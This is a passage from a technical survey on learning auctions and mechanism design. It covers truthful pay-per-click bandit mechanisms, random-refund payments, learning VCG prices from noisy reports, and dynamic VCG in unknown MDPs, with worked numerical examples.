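up to logarithms, where b > 1 is larger for smoother problems. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, and it is the first for this kind of feedback with sublinear regret for all kernels in the widely used Matérn family. But learning can be very slow. With b = 2 the regret grows as K^(11/12), and reducing the average loss to a tenth of its initial level takes about 10¹² episodes, ignoring constants. For very smooth problems, the rate approaches √K.

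The theory of optimism is much weaker for deep networks. Practitioners add exploration bonuses to deep reinforcement learning. One such bonus is the error of a second network trained to predict something about each new state, since this error tends to be larger in unfamiliar states. These bonuses are heuristics, without a proof that they give upper confidence bounds.

The eluder dimension does not help either, because it can be enormous even for a single neuron. In d dimensions, we can choose exponentially many unit vectors such that no two have an inner product above 1/2. If x is one of these vectors, the neuron max(0, 2xᵀz − 1) outputs 1 when the input z equals x and 0 when z is any of the other chosen vectors. This is the earlier family of functions that are 1 at a single point, now with exponentially many points. If the reward function can be any such neuron, every learner needs exponentially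 many trials in the worst case, so the difficulty is not specific to optimism. Networks used in practice may be much easier to learn, but existing proofs do not yet show why. Kernel results apply to very wide networks that behave like a fixed kernel during training and so do not learn new features.

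## Pay-per-click auctions: what truthful bidding costs a learning auctioneer

Auctioning a single advertising slot is an ordinary bandit problem with one arm per advertisement, so it doesn't require methods for large state spaces. UCB1 would work well if advertisers reported their values honestly, but the difficulty is giving them a reason to do so.

Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins (2008), in *Characterizing Truthful Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms*, study a pay-per-click auction in which each of n advertisers knows her value v_i for a click. Nobody knows the click rates ρ_i, the probabilities that a user who sees an ad will click on it. Each advertiser submits a single per-click bid b_i before the first round. In each of T rounds, the auctioneer shows one ad and sees whether the user clicks, and the advertisers pay after the last round. Welfare regret is T times the highest ρ_i·v_i, minus the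 expected value of the clicks that the advertisers receive.

### The second-price rule weighted by click rate

If the auctioneer knew the click rates, a version of the second-price auction would work. The ad with the highest product of click rate and bid, ρ_i·b_i, wins. For each click, the winner pays the second-highest product divided by the winner's own click rate. Suppose Ana bids 10 with a click rate of 0.1, and Ben bids 6 with a click rate of 0.2. The products are 1 and 1.2, so Ben wins and pays 1/0.2 = 5 per click. This is the lowest bid that would still have won, so he can't gain by changing his bid.

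Devanur and Kakade (2009) point out in *The Price of Truthfulness for Pay-Per-Click Auctions* that any positive weights can replace the click rates, as long as the weights don't depend on the bids. With the wrong weights, the auctioneer may show the wrong ad, but advertisers still have no reason to misreport their value per click. Upper confidence bounds don't meet this condition because they depend on which ads the auctioneer has shown, which in turn depends on the bids.

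A simplified example has two rounds. The upper bound on each click rate starts at 1. It stays there if the ad gets a click, and falls to 0.5 if the auctioneer shows the ad and nobody clicks. In each round the auctioneer applies the second-price rule with these bounds as weights. Ana's value is 10, Ben bids 9, and both true click rates are 0.5.

If Ana bids 10, she wins the first round at a price of 9 per click. If she gets a click, she wins the second round at the same price. If not, her product falls to 5 and Ben wins. Her expected gain is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. If she bids 8, the auctioneer shows Ben's ad first. With probability 0.5 nobody clicks on it, Ben's product falls to 4.5, and Ana wins the second round at a price of 4.5. Her expected gain is 0.5 × 0.5 × 5.5 = 1.375. Ana gains more by underbidding because the auctioneer shows Ben's ad first, and her price falls if nobody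 clicks on it.

### Payments that depend on clicks nobody saw

A different payment rule might remove this incentive, but there is little choice of rules. Roger Myerson proved in 1981, for auctions of a single item, which payments make bidders truthful, and Archer and Tardos later extended the result. Let C(x) be the number of clicks an advertiser gets if she bids x and the other bids stay the same. Truthful payments exist only if C never falls as x rises. If a bid of zero costs nothing, an advertiser who bids b must pay

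b·C(b) − ∫₀ᵇ C(x) dx.

So the auctioneer has to know how many clicks an advertiser would have received at every lower bid. Suppose Ana bids 10 and gets a click in both rounds. She would also have had two clicks at any bid between 9 and 10. Below 9, the auctioneer would have shown Ben's ad first. If Ben had got a click, Ana would have had none, and her payment must be 20 − 2 = 18. If he hadn't, she would have had one click at any bid between 4.5 and 9, and her payment must be 20 − 2 − 4.5 = 13.5. Because the auctioneer showed Ana's ad in the first round, it cannot know whether Ben would have got a click, and so which payment is right.

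An earlier auction by Gonen and Pavlov has this fault. They believed it was truthful, but Devanur and Kakade observe that the only prices that would make it truthful depend on unobserved clicks.

### Exploration without bids

Babaioff and colleagues work out which deterministic mechanisms avoid the problem. They require truthfulness for every click sequence, so even an advertiser who knew in advance which displays would lead to clicks could not gain by misreporting. They call a round influential if a click in it can change which ad the auctioneer shows later. A mechanism is exploration-separated if the choice of ad in every influential round does not depend on the bids. In the example, the first round is influential and who gets it depends on the bids, so the mechanism isn't exploration-separated.

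For two advertisers, and under technical conditions given below, they prove that truthful payments exist if and only if the allocation rule is exploration-separated and an advertiser who raises her bid never loses a round she would otherwise have had. With more advertisers, the exact condition is weaker. If a round can influence whether an advertiser gets a later display, she must not be able to change the allocation in that round by raising her bid.

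An exploration-separated rule has welfare regret of at least order n^(1/3)·T^(2/3). For two advertisers, the argument has roughly two cases. If the auctioneer explores for more than about T^(2/3) rounds, many of those rounds go to one ad even when the other is worth twice as much, because exploration ignores the bids. Each such round loses a constant amount, so the total loss is at least order T^(2/3). If the auctioneer explores less, it will often settle on the wrong ad, because telling a click rate of 0.5 from one of 0.5 + T^(−1/3) takes about T^(2/3) displays. It then loses T^(−1/3) per round, which also adds up to order T^(2/3). With a million rounds, the difference in click rates is 0.01 and detecting it takes around 10,000 displays.

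UCB1 avoids this trade-off because it also learns from the rounds it uses to earn rewards. The difference in regret is even larger when one ad is clearly the best. UCB1's regret is then only logarithmic, but an exploration-separated rule with worst-case regret of order T^(2/3) must still have regret of almost that order.

Explore-then-commit is therefore close to the best deterministic choice here, although it is wasteful in an ordinary bandit. In the version by Babaioff and colleagues, the exploratory displays are free, and the ad with the highest product of bid and observed clicks then gets the remaining rounds at the weighted second price. With two advertisers and a million rounds, each gets about 15,000 free displays. The regret matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. *Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms for Multi-Slot Sponsored Search Auctions* (2010) finds that truthful mechanisms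 for several advertising slots must also separate exploration from exploitation in some form.

### The seller's revenue

Devanur and Kakade independently reached a parallel result for revenue. Even with known click rates, a truthful auction can't collect the winner's full value, so they compare revenue with T times the second-highest ρ_i·b_i, the revenue of the weighted second-price auction when the rates are known. They prove that the shortfall must be at least of order T^(2/3) with two bidders, and give an auction whose shortfall is of order n^(1/3)·T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors.

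Their auction also starts with free rounds, but then weights bids by upper confidence bounds on the click rates. Optimism guides exploration in UCB1, but here it keeps the price from being too low, since exploration is already over. Overestimated click rates make the second-highest product of bid and click rate at least as large as the true one, so revenue falls short only to the extent that the auctioneer overestimates the winner's click rate.

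Devanur and Kakade call the extra factor of T^(1/6) over the usual √T regret rate the "price of truthfulness". The comparison with ordinary bandit algorithms is clearer for welfare than for revenue, because a bandit algorithm's regret is measured against the highest expected value, while Devanur and Kakade measure revenue regret against the second-highest.

### What the lower bounds assume

Several conditions recur in these theorems. A rule is scale-free if multiplying all bids by the same number doesn't change the allocation. It is non-degenerate if, roughly, a small enough change in a bid doesn't change the allocation. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) means that an advertiser who changes her bid can't move a display from one rival to another, which always holds with two advertisers. All the results below also assume that the auctioneer shows an ad in every round.

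| Source | Lower bound | Advertisers | Truthfulness required | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins | Welfare, n^(1/3)·T^(2/3) | Two, or more with IIA | For every click sequence | Deterministic, scale-free, non-degenerate; payment goes to zero with the bid |
| Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins | Welfare, T^(2/3) | Two, or more with IIA | For every click sequence | As above but not scale-free; the range of possible values must be large enough |
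| Devanur and Kakade | Revenue, T^(2/3) | Two | For every click sequence | Scale-free, non-degenerate; new bids and payments in every round |
| Devanur and Kakade | Revenue, T^(2/3) | Two | Except with a small constant probability over clicks | Scale-free; one bid, payments may wait until the end |

Choosing at random among mechanisms of this kind doesn't help, because the welfare bound also holds for random mixtures of exploration-separated rules, and the revenue bound for randomised auctions that are truthful for every random draw. These bounds arise because the auctioneer must compute truthful payments. Kandasamy and colleagues prove a T^(2/3) bound that comes instead from the difficulty of estimating VCG prices, which remains even when everyone reports honestly.

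### Random refunds

The bound no longer applies if honest bidding only has to be best on average over the auctioneer's random draws. Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins (2010), in *Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation*, use this weaker requirement to recover regret of order √T by estimating the integral in the payment formula from a single run of the allocation rule.

Before the first round, the auctioneer keeps each bid with probability 1 − q and otherwise replaces it with a random lower bid. The auctioneer then runs the allocation rule once on the resulting bids. Every advertiser pays her original bid for each click, and if her bid was lowered, she also gets a refund of 1/q times that payment. Her clicks at the random lower bid are a sample of what the integral measures, and the factor 1/q corrects for taking that sample only with probability q.

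Lowering bids at random changes how many clicks an advertiser can expect, so the refund has to match the integral for the changed rule. The auctioneer therefore draws the lower bid uniformly between zero and the original. After each draw, with probability q, the auctioneer draws again between zero and the latest bid.

Suppose Ana bids 10 and the auctioneer lowers her bid with probability q = 0.01. She gets one click if the resulting bid is above 6, and the correct payment is 6. With probability 0.99, her bid is unchanged and she pays 10. With probability about 0.004, the auctioneer lowers her bid but it stays above 6, and she receives 990. Otherwise, she gets no click and pays nothing. Her average payment is about 5.97, but the standard deviation is about 63.

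An honest advertiser never pays more than her value for the clicks, whatever the random draws, so the auctioneer bears the risk of a large loss. The welfare lost through changed bids is at most q·n·T times the largest possible bid. Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins set q = 1/T, which makes this loss negligible, but with a million rounds, a refund can then be a million times what the advertiser paid. Setting q = 1/√T would reduce that multiple to 1,000 and keep the √T rate for a fixed number of advertisers. An auctioneer who runs many independent auctions can average out some of the risk.

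Wilkens and Sivan proved in *Single-Call Mechanisms* (2010) that no other general method has a better worst-case trade-off between variance and lost welfare. A method designed for a particular allocation rule might do better.

The refunds require an allocation rule under which a higher bid never brings fewer clicks. UCB1 satisfies this on average over the clicks, but not for every click sequence. In the two-round example, suppose neither ad would get a click in the first round and both would in the second. Ana gets no clicks if she bids 10, because her one display comes in the first round, but she gets one click if she bids 8. But on average, she gets 0.75 clicks with a bid of 10 and 0.25 with a bid of 8. Applying the payment formula to these averages gives her an expected gain of 1.875 from bidding 10 and 1.375 from bidding 8, so she does better by bidding honestly. UCB1 with random refunds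 is therefore truthful on average over clicks and refunds, with regret of order √(nT ln T).

Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins designed another allocation rule, NewCB, for auctions that must be truthful whatever the clicks turn out to be. The ads take turns, and the auctioneer drops an ad when the upper bound on its expected value falls below the lower bound of another. The turns of dropped ads go to the first remaining ad on a fixed list, and the auctioneer ignores the results of those extra displays when updating the bounds. NewCB has the same order of regret as UCB1, and an advertiser never loses a display by bidding higher. It is also deterministic, which confirms that deterministic mechanisms do badly because they lack the information to compute payments, not because good allocation rules must sometimes take displays away from an advertiser who bids more.

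*Multi-parameter Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation* (2013) extends the refunds to bidders with more than one private number, but the allocation rule must then satisfy cycle-monotonicity, a much stricter condition.

### Easier targets

Another way around the lower bound is to measure regret differently. In *A Dominant Strategy Truthful, Deterministic Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanism with Logarithmic Regret*, Padmanabhan, Bhat and colleagues (2017) ignore losses from ads within a margin Δ of the best. Their deterministic mechanism, Δ-UCB, is truthful and has logarithmic regret by this measure. This does not contradict the T^(2/3) bound, whose proof relies on ads that are almost equally good. Ordinary regret can still grow in proportion to T, by up to Δ per round.

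Ghalme, Jain and colleagues (2017), in *Thompson Sampling Based Mechanisms for Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, instead weaken the truthfulness requirement. In their model, a buyer repeatedly hires one of several providers, whose costs are private and whose chances of doing the job well are unknown. A good job is worth M to the buyer. In each round the buyer draws a plausible success rate θ_i for every provider and hires the one with the highest M·θ_i − b_i, where b_i is now the cost the provider reports. The mechanism TSM-R pays that provider the highest cost it could have reported and still won, given the draws. Welfare regret is logarithmic on a fixed problem, and no provider can gain within the current round by misreporting.

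A second version, TSM-D, bases payments on average past performance plus confidence terms. This reduces the variance further, but a provider may occasionally lose money or gain from misreporting, though this becomes less likely over time. In simulations with two providers and 5,000 rounds, the best provider's earnings varied much less under both versions than under UCB1 with random refunds and q = 0.2.

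This is hardly a like-for-like comparison, because Ghalme and colleagues assume that providers care only about the current round. That rules out Ana's strategy of losing now to get a better price later. Under that assumption, and with a new bid in each round, the simple auction with upper confidence bounds as weights would also be truthful without random refunds, because the current bid can't affect the current weights. Most of the reduction in variance therefore seems to come from assuming short-sighted bidders rather than from Thompson sampling.

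## Learning the VCG mechanism when bidders do not know their values

In pay-per-click auctions, advertisers know what a click is worth to them, and only the click rates are unknown. A cloud customer may not know what a service is worth to her until she has used it, so the seller can't ask for a bid in advance and has to learn her value from what she reports after each round. Kandasamy and colleagues study whether a seller can run the VCG mechanism this way. They find that the right prices are harder to learn than the best outcome, and optimism helps mainly with learning the outcome.

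### The VCG rule

VCG stands for Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, who developed the mechanism between 1961 and 1973. Write V(ω) for the welfare of an outcome ω, and V₋ᵢ(ω) for the same sum without agent i's value. The mechanism picks the outcome ω* with the highest welfare and charges agent i

p_i = max_ω V₋ᵢ(ω) − V₋ᵢ(ω*).

Suppose a seller has one item that costs nothing to supply, and Ana, Ben and Cara value it at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Ana gets the item. Without her, the best outcome would be worth 0.6 to the others, and with her they get nothing, so she pays 0.6. Ben pays nothing, because the others get 0.9 in total whether he takes part or not, and the same is true of Cara.

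For a single item, this is the second-price auction. The formula also applies when several agents get something at once. For example, a cloud provider may be able to cheaply serve two customers on the same machines if one mostly needs memory and the other mostly needs processing power. Under VCG prices, the customers receive some of that saving.

The mechanism is truthful because an agent's utility, her value minus her price, equals V(ω*) − max_ω V₋ᵢ(ω). Her report can't change the second term. The mechanism chooses the outcome that maximises the first term according to the reports, so she does best when her report is correct.

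Ana's price is Ben's value, but an efficient seller never gives Ben the item. After finding the best outcome, a seller who keeps choosing it learns nothing more about the price.

### Regret for welfare, agents and seller

In Kandasamy and colleagues' model, values stay fixed for all T rounds. In each round, the seller chooses an outcome and prices. Each agent then receives a random reward whose mean is her value for what she got, and reports a number to the seller. Only she sees the reward, whereas in a click auction the auctioneer also sees the clicks. She can therefore lie in every round, not just in a single bid at the start.

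Kandasamy and colleagues compare the results with those of a VCG mechanism run with all the values known. Welfare regret is the total welfare lost. Each agent's regret is the utility she would have had under VCG minus the utility she gets, and the seller's regret is defined the same way. The regrets of the seller and all the agents add up to the welfare regret, because payments only move utility between them.

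A mechanism can therefore have low welfare regret and still charge the wrong prices. Suppose the seller gives Ana the item in every round but charges 0.65 instead of 0.6. Welfare regret is zero, Ana's regret is 0.05T and the seller's is −0.05T. At a price of 0.55, Ana's regret is −0.05T and the seller's is 0.05T. To penalise both overcharging and undercharging, Kandasamy and colleagues define the VCG regret as the largest of three quantities: n times the welfare regret, the sum of the agents' regrets, and the seller's regret. In this example it is 0.05T at either price.

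Truthfulness and individual rationality hold only asymptotically. This is arguably acceptable because an agent who doesn't know her own value is unlikely to work out an elaborate strategy for a per-round gain that shrinks towards zero.

### Why prices take longer to learn than outcomes

UCB1 would soon stop giving Ben the item. By the standard bound, he gets it at most about 8 ln T / 0.3² times in T rounds. That is about 1,200 times in a million rounds, and the welfare lost is below 400. If the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, the typical error in Ben's average after 1,200 trials is about 0.014. Ana's price has the same error, which adds up to about 14,000 over a million rounds.

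The seller can reduce the error by serving Ben more often, but each test round loses a fixed amount of welfare, so m tests lose an amount of order m. The remaining error in the price is of order 1/√m in each of T rounds, or T/√m in total. The two amounts balance when m is of order T^(2/3), as with explore-then-commit in a bandit. With a million rounds, this means about 10,000 tests and a total loss of order 10,000.

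Kandasamy and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this trade-off. For any algorithm with n ≥ 2 agents and T ≥ 128n rounds, there is a problem on which the expected VCG regret is at least

(1/50)·(n − 1)^(4/3)·T^(2/3),

even if every agent reports honestly. With ten agents and a million rounds, this is about 3,700.

The proof uses two problems, each with two agents, that look the same to a seller who always chooses the best outcome. In both problems, the best outcome is worth 1/2 to each agent. A second outcome is worth 0 to agent 1 in both problems, but its value to agent 2 is 1/2 in the first problem and 1/2 + δ in the second. A third outcome is the same with the agents' roles reversed. The VCG price for each agent is therefore 0 in the first problem and δ in the second. To tell the problems apart, the seller has to try the inferior outcomes, and each trial reduces welfare by about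 1/2.

Kandasamy and colleagues choose δ of order T^(−1/3), which is about 0.025 for a million rounds. Detecting a difference this small takes thousands of trials. A seller who doesn't detect it charges prices that are wrong by at least δ/2 on average in one of the two problems.

The bound depends on counting the seller's regret. The seller's revenue may not matter if the seller is one team in a company and the agents are other teams. Kandasamy and colleagues note that regret of order √T is then possible for both welfare and the agents, provided the agents are honest. To achieve this, the seller picks the outcome with the highest upper confidence bound on welfare and sets prices that favour the agents. This mechanism isn't truthful. They suspect, but have not proved, that any truthful mechanism would do worse than √T.

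### VCG-Learn

The VCG-Learn algorithm combines free trials with choosing outcomes optimistically. Let L be the number of different allocations an agent can receive, and E the smallest number of rounds in which every agent can try every allocation. If there are five service levels and each customer can receive any level regardless of what the others receive, E is 5 however many customers there are. With one item and ten agents, E is 10 because only one agent can have the item at a time.

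The seller divides the rounds into brackets. Bracket b begins with E rounds of free trials, followed by ⌊(5/6)·E·√b⌋ rounds in which the seller charges prices. For E = 10, the first bracket has 10 free and 8 priced rounds, while the hundredth has 10 free and 83 priced ones. After a million rounds, about 31,000 have been free. The seller doesn't need to know T in advance, because the share of free rounds falls at the right rate whatever T is.

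For every agent and allocation, the seller averages the reported rewards and computes a confidence interval. In priced rounds, it chooses the outcome with the highest upper bound on welfare, which is the seller's own known value plus the sum of the agents' upper bounds. Because the seller learns each agent's values separately, it has nL numbers to estimate for n agents with L possible allocations each. For example, ten customers with five service levels have 50 unknown values but nearly 10 million possible outcomes.

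An agent's VCG price is the best welfare without the agent minus the others' welfare at the chosen outcome. VCG-Learn uses an upper bound for one term and a lower bound for the other, so the direction of the error in the price is known with high probability. Seller-favouring prices use the upper bound for the first term and the lower bound for the second, and agent-favouring prices do the opposite.

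Suppose the interval for each bidder's value for the item extends 0.1 either side of the true value, and the value of getting nothing is known to be zero. Under seller-favouring prices, Ana pays 0.7, the upper bound on Ben's value. Ben gets nothing but pays 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2, because his price is the upper bound on Ana's value minus the lower bound. Cara also pays 0.2. Under agent-favouring prices, Ana pays 0.5, while Ben and Cara each receive 0.2 from the seller. Revenue is 1.1 under seller-favouring prices and 0.1 under agent-favouring prices, compared with 0.6 under VCG.

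These errors shrink as data accumulate, but the regret bounds depend heavily on the number of agents because every agent's price includes errors in the estimates of many other agents' values. Kandasamy and colleagues point out that paying agents also violates a standard requirement that money never flow from the seller to the agents.

### Explore-then-commit or optimism

The seller also chooses which reports to use in the estimates. The explore-then-commit version uses only reports from free rounds, while the optimistic version uses reports from all rounds. Combined with the choice of prices, this gives four versions, with the following rates up to logarithmic factors.

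| Version | Gain from misreporting | Loss of an honest agent | VCG regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore-then-commit, agent-favouring | E^(1/3)·T^(2/3) | E^(1/3)·T^(2/3) | n²·E^(1/3)·T^(2/3) |
| Explore-then-commit, seller-favouring | E^(1/3)·T^(2/3) | n·E^(1/3)·T^(2/3) | n²·E^(1/3)·T^(2/3) |
| Optimistic, agent-favouring | n·E^(1/3)·T^(2/3) | √(LT) | n²·E^(1/3)·T^(2/3) |
| Optimistic, seller-favouring | n·E^(1/3)·T^(2/3) | n√(LT) | n²·E^(1/3)·T^(2/3) |

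Optimism protects honest agents better against loss. An agent loses money if the seller overestimates what her allocation is worth to her. Under the optimistic version, Ana's reports from priced rounds correct such an overestimate quickly, because she gets the item in most of those rounds. The explore-then-commit version discards these reports.

Optimism also reduces part of the welfare regret. The explore-then-commit rate for welfare is n·E^(1/3)·T^(2/3), while the optimistic rate is n√(LT) + V_max·E^(1/3)·T^(2/3), where V_max is the largest possible welfare. With one item, V_max is 1, so the T^(2/3) term no longer grows with n except through E. This term comes from the welfare lost in the free rounds, which the seller still needs to estimate prices.

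But optimism weakens truthfulness, because an agent's reports can change what the seller learns about the other agents. In the seller-favouring version, Ana pays the upper bound on Ben's value. If she reports low rewards for a while, Ben gets the item more often and his confidence interval narrows. If his upper bound falls from 0.7 to 0.65, Ana pays 0.05 less once she reports honestly again and wins the item back. She can't do this under explore-then-commit, because all data about Ben come from free rounds that she can't influence.

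The free rounds limit her gain in the optimistic version too, because they narrow Ben's interval whatever she does. The proof also requires the other agents to be stationary, meaning that each draws her reports for a given allocation from a fixed distribution. Honest agents are stationary, and so is an agent who always reports half of her reward. The optimistic version is therefore asymptotically truthful for an agent whose rivals are honest or lie in such simple ways, while the explore-then-commit guarantee holds whatever the others do.

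An agent who knows her values can submit them as bids before the first round. Under explore-then-commit, honest bidding is then exactly optimal for her, not just asymptotically. With agent-favouring prices, such bidding never loses her money in either version.

When agents report rewards, the guarantees are useful only over very long runs. The explore-then-commit bound on the gain from lying is 10σ·√(ln(LT))·E^(1/3)·T^(2/3) + 4, where σ measures the noise in the rewards. With ten agents, one item and σ = 0.5, the bound is about 410,000 after a million rounds, or 0.41 per round, which is large when values lie between 0 and 1. The bound falls to 0.01 per round only after about 170 billion rounds. The true gain may be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't prove that it is.

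### What the simulation shows

Kandasamy and colleagues simulated ten agents competing for one item over 3,000 rounds and averaged the results over 50 runs. The agents' values ranged from 0.2 to 0.9, and the noise was large compared with the differences between these values. The optimistic version did better than explore-then-commit in all their comparisons, which covered welfare, the seller and several agents. As expected, the agents and the seller each had lower regret when the prices favoured them.

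Nine of the ten agents had negative regret throughout, so they did better than under VCG with known values, where they would never get the item. Here they sometimes got it for free. By the bracket formula, almost a fifth of the 3,000 rounds were free. If the values were evenly spaced, these rounds alone reduced welfare by about 200, whichever version the seller used, and the seller lost nearly 500 in revenue.

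That loss of revenue is consistent with the theory. With seller-favouring prices, the seller's regret is of order V_max·E^(1/3)·T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, which is about 450 here.

The simulation measures only regret and doesn't test how much an agent could gain by lying. This matters for the comparison because the argument for explore-then-commit is that it protects better against lies.

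### When there is no seller to absorb the difference

VCG-Learn needs a seller who can keep a surplus or cover a deficit. In some markets, participants trade only with each other, so payments should add up to zero, but VCG payments usually don't. *Data Sharing Markets* (Rasouli and Jordan, 2021) addresses this problem for banks or hospitals that share data. The agents in its model know their own values, so nothing has to be learned. Its solution uses a property of data that most goods lack.

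An intermediary can lower the quality of the data it passes to one bank, for example by adding noise, without affecting any other bank. Rasouli and Jordan's mixed-VCG mechanism uses this reduction in quality as a second form of payment, called data money. Suppose VCG would charge three banks 5, 1 and −4, leaving a surplus of 2. The intermediary instead charges the first bank 3 and gives it data worth 2 less. The monetary payments are then 3, 1 and −4, which add up to zero.

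Each bank has the same utility as under ordinary VCG, so the mechanism remains truthful and individually rational. Total welfare falls by exactly the surplus, which is 2 in this example. If VCG would run a deficit, the intermediary has to improve the data instead, which may be expensive. Rasouli and Jordan therefore suggest adding some noise to all data at the start and removing it where necessary, although this lowers welfare further.

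Combining mixed-VCG with learning would be harder than learning VCG alone. To replace a payment of 2 with noise, the intermediary has to know how much noise reduces the data's value to the bank by exactly 2. If values are unknown, it would have to learn the data's value at many quality levels, and errors would affect both total welfare and how it is divided.

The same work shows that ordinary prices can be enough when values are known. If an agent's cost of sharing data is the sum of separate costs for each recipient, she can charge each recipient the cost of sharing with them. She is then willing to supply anyone who wants to buy, and she never runs out because data can be copied. These prices form a competitive equilibrium and support any outcome that maximises welfare.

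### Simpler questions for the agents

Even after using a service, a customer may find it hard to say how much it was worth to her. Robertson and Koyejo (2023), in *No Bidding, No Regret*, ask her only whether it was worth more than some amount c. They have in mind buyers of AI-generated text and pictures, who can't judge a product before they see it.

With a small probability, the mechanism gives the good for free to a random agent, draws c uniformly between 0 and 1, and asks her whether the good was worth at least c. Otherwise, it sells the good to the agent with the highest estimated value, charges her the second-highest estimate, and asks whether the good was worth that price. Because c is uniform, an agent who values the good at 0.6 says yes to the first question 60% of the time on average. If her value varies, the share of yes answers approaches its mean.

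Regret in welfare and revenue is again of order T^(2/3), up to logarithms, when the estimation error after t samples is of order 1/√t. Robertson and Koyejo obtain √T regret if the error falls as 1/t. Averages of noisy reports don't converge that quickly, so this result doesn't contradict the lower bound.

Robertson and Koyejo tested the mechanism in a simulation that assigned toxic comments to ten workers for labelling over 5,000 rounds. Each worker was upset by one category of comment, such as threats or insults, but didn't know which. The mechanism learned to assign comments to workers who minded them less. It achieved welfare competitive with a method that received exact numbers, and much higher than random assignment. They also mention that agents could open several accounts to collect more free goods. VCG-Learn looks open to the same abuse because it gives every agent free trials in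 every bracket.

In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2025) ask agents to compare two allocations. Their example is an electricity grid that pays households to use less power at busy times. The planner wants to achieve the necessary reduction with the least total discomfort. A household may not know how many dollars would make up for a colder bedroom, but it can say whether it would rather turn down the heating there or in the living room.

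The answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. An agent prefers a to a′ with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is how much more utility a gives her. If a costs her 1 less than a′, she prefers a about 73% of the time. Her cost is a weighted sum of d known features, and the planner estimates the weights by maximum likelihood. The planner can learn only differences in cost from comparisons, so it must also assume that some allocation has zero cost for every agent.

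Landolt and colleagues choose the questions by D-optimal design, which maximizes the determinant of a matrix of feature differences. The analysis of LSVI-UCB used a similar determinant to measure how much information the learner has. With d features, the planner needs at most d(d + 1)/2 different questions, regardless of the number of allocations, and can repeat them any number of times. For five features, this is 15 questions.

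If the planner asks each agent Q questions and then allocates once, an agent can gain at most order d/√Q by misreporting, up to logarithms, and an honest agent can lose at most about the same amount. For repeated allocation, Landolt and colleagues use the bracket schedule of VCG-Learn, and the gain from misreporting, an honest agent's loss and the welfare regret are all of order T^(2/3), up to logarithms. Their algorithm doesn't use optimism. It chooses questions without looking at earlier answers, so an agent can't influence what the planner learns about the others.

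During exploration, the planner pays each agent twice the maximum possible cost for every pair she compares. The theorem doesn't bound the planner's own regret, so these payments don't weaken its guarantee. She might be able to explore with smaller payments, but we can't tell from the lower bound on VCG regret, because that regret includes the seller's.

In a simulation of the electricity market with 1,000 questions per agent, one household answered as if its costs were higher or lower than they were. When the planner paid each household its estimated cost, overstating costs raised the household's utility by up to 0.22. Under VCG, the largest gain from any of the four distortions tested was 0.03. The costs were synthetic and the lies were simple, so a household with a better strategy might gain more. The test still supports using VCG payments even when the planner has only noisy comparisons.

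All these models assume that an allocation has no effect on later rounds. *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Unknown Environments* (2025) drops that assumption and again obtains regret of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors.

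## Learning VCG prices when allocations change the future

A machine that runs a heavy job today may be out of service tomorrow, and a bidder who already holds a radio licence may value the next one differently. VCG-Learn ignores such effects because its prices cover only the losses an agent causes the others in the same round. When allocations affect the future, the price must also cover the losses the agent causes them later. To calculate that price, the seller has to know how it would have run the market without the agent.

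### The Markov VCG mechanism

*Learning Dynamic Mechanisms in Unknown Environments* (Qiu, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) treats each of T rounds as an episode of H steps in an MDP. The state describes the market, and the seller's action is an allocation. At every step, each of n agents receives a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on the state and the allocation, and reports it to the seller. The seller may also receive a reward.

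Let R be the sum of all these rewards and R₋ᵢ the same sum without agent i's reward. V^π(R) is the expected total of R over an episode under policy π, and V*(R) is the highest total that any policy achieves. The Markov VCG mechanism runs the policy π* that achieves V*(R) and charges agent i

p_i = V*(R₋ᵢ) − V^{π*}(R₋ᵢ).

This is the static VCG formula with policies in place of outcomes, and it is truthful for the same reason. If the seller runs policy π, the agent's expected utility is V^π(R) − V*(R₋ᵢ), and her report affects only the first term.

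Suppose Ana and Ben share a machine for two days, and only one of them can use it each day. On the first day, using it is worth 6 to Ana and 3 to Ben. On the second day, it is worth 1 to Ana and 4 to Ben. Ana's job on the first day breaks the machine with probability 0.5, in which case nobody can use it on the second day. Ben's job never breaks it.

The best policy gives the machine to Ana on the first day and, if it still works, to Ben on the second. Expected welfare is 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 8, compared with 3 + 4 = 7 if Ben uses it on both days. Without Ana, Ben would get 7. With her, he expects 2, so she pays 5. Of this, 3 is for the first day Ben gives up and 2 is for the risk to his second day. Without Ben, Ana would expect 6 + 0.5 × 1 = 6.5. With him, she gets 6, so he pays 0.5.

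A separate second-price auction on the first day would charge Ana only 3, and it could also pick the wrong winner. If Ana's job always broke the machine, the best policy would let Ben use it on both days, but Ana would still win the first auction.

Parkes and Singh brought MDPs into mechanism design in 2003, for agents who arrive and leave over time. In Bergemann and Välimäki's 2010 dynamic pivot mechanism, each agent pays in every period for the loss her presence causes the others through that period's decision. These mechanisms need accurate transition probabilities, and agents must know what allocations are worth to them. Qiu and colleagues study a seller who knows neither the transition probabilities nor these values in advance.

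### Policies that the seller never runs

Ana's price depends on how well Ben would do with the machine on both days, but a seller who has found the best policy never gives it to him on the first day. An optimistic learner therefore soon stops collecting data about Ben's first day, and the error in Ana's price hardly shrinks. The same happens with UCB1 and the losing bidder in the single-item auction.

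An MDP makes this problem worse. VCG-Learn can give any agent any allocation in a free round, but the best policy without Ana may lead through states that are hard to reach. Suppose that without her the seller would spend nine steps preparing a data centre for Ben's project, which pays off at the tenth. If the seller tried allocations at random, it would almost never see the project pay off, so it could not tell how much Ben loses because of Ana's presence.

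Qiu and colleagues use reward-free exploration, which collects a single data set for all the reward functions R₋ᵢ and ignores the agents' reports when deciding where to explore. If the seller ran a separate optimistic learner for each reward function, it would need n sets of exploration rounds, and agents could steer the exploration by lying because each learner would follow the reported rewards.

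### Exploring for information

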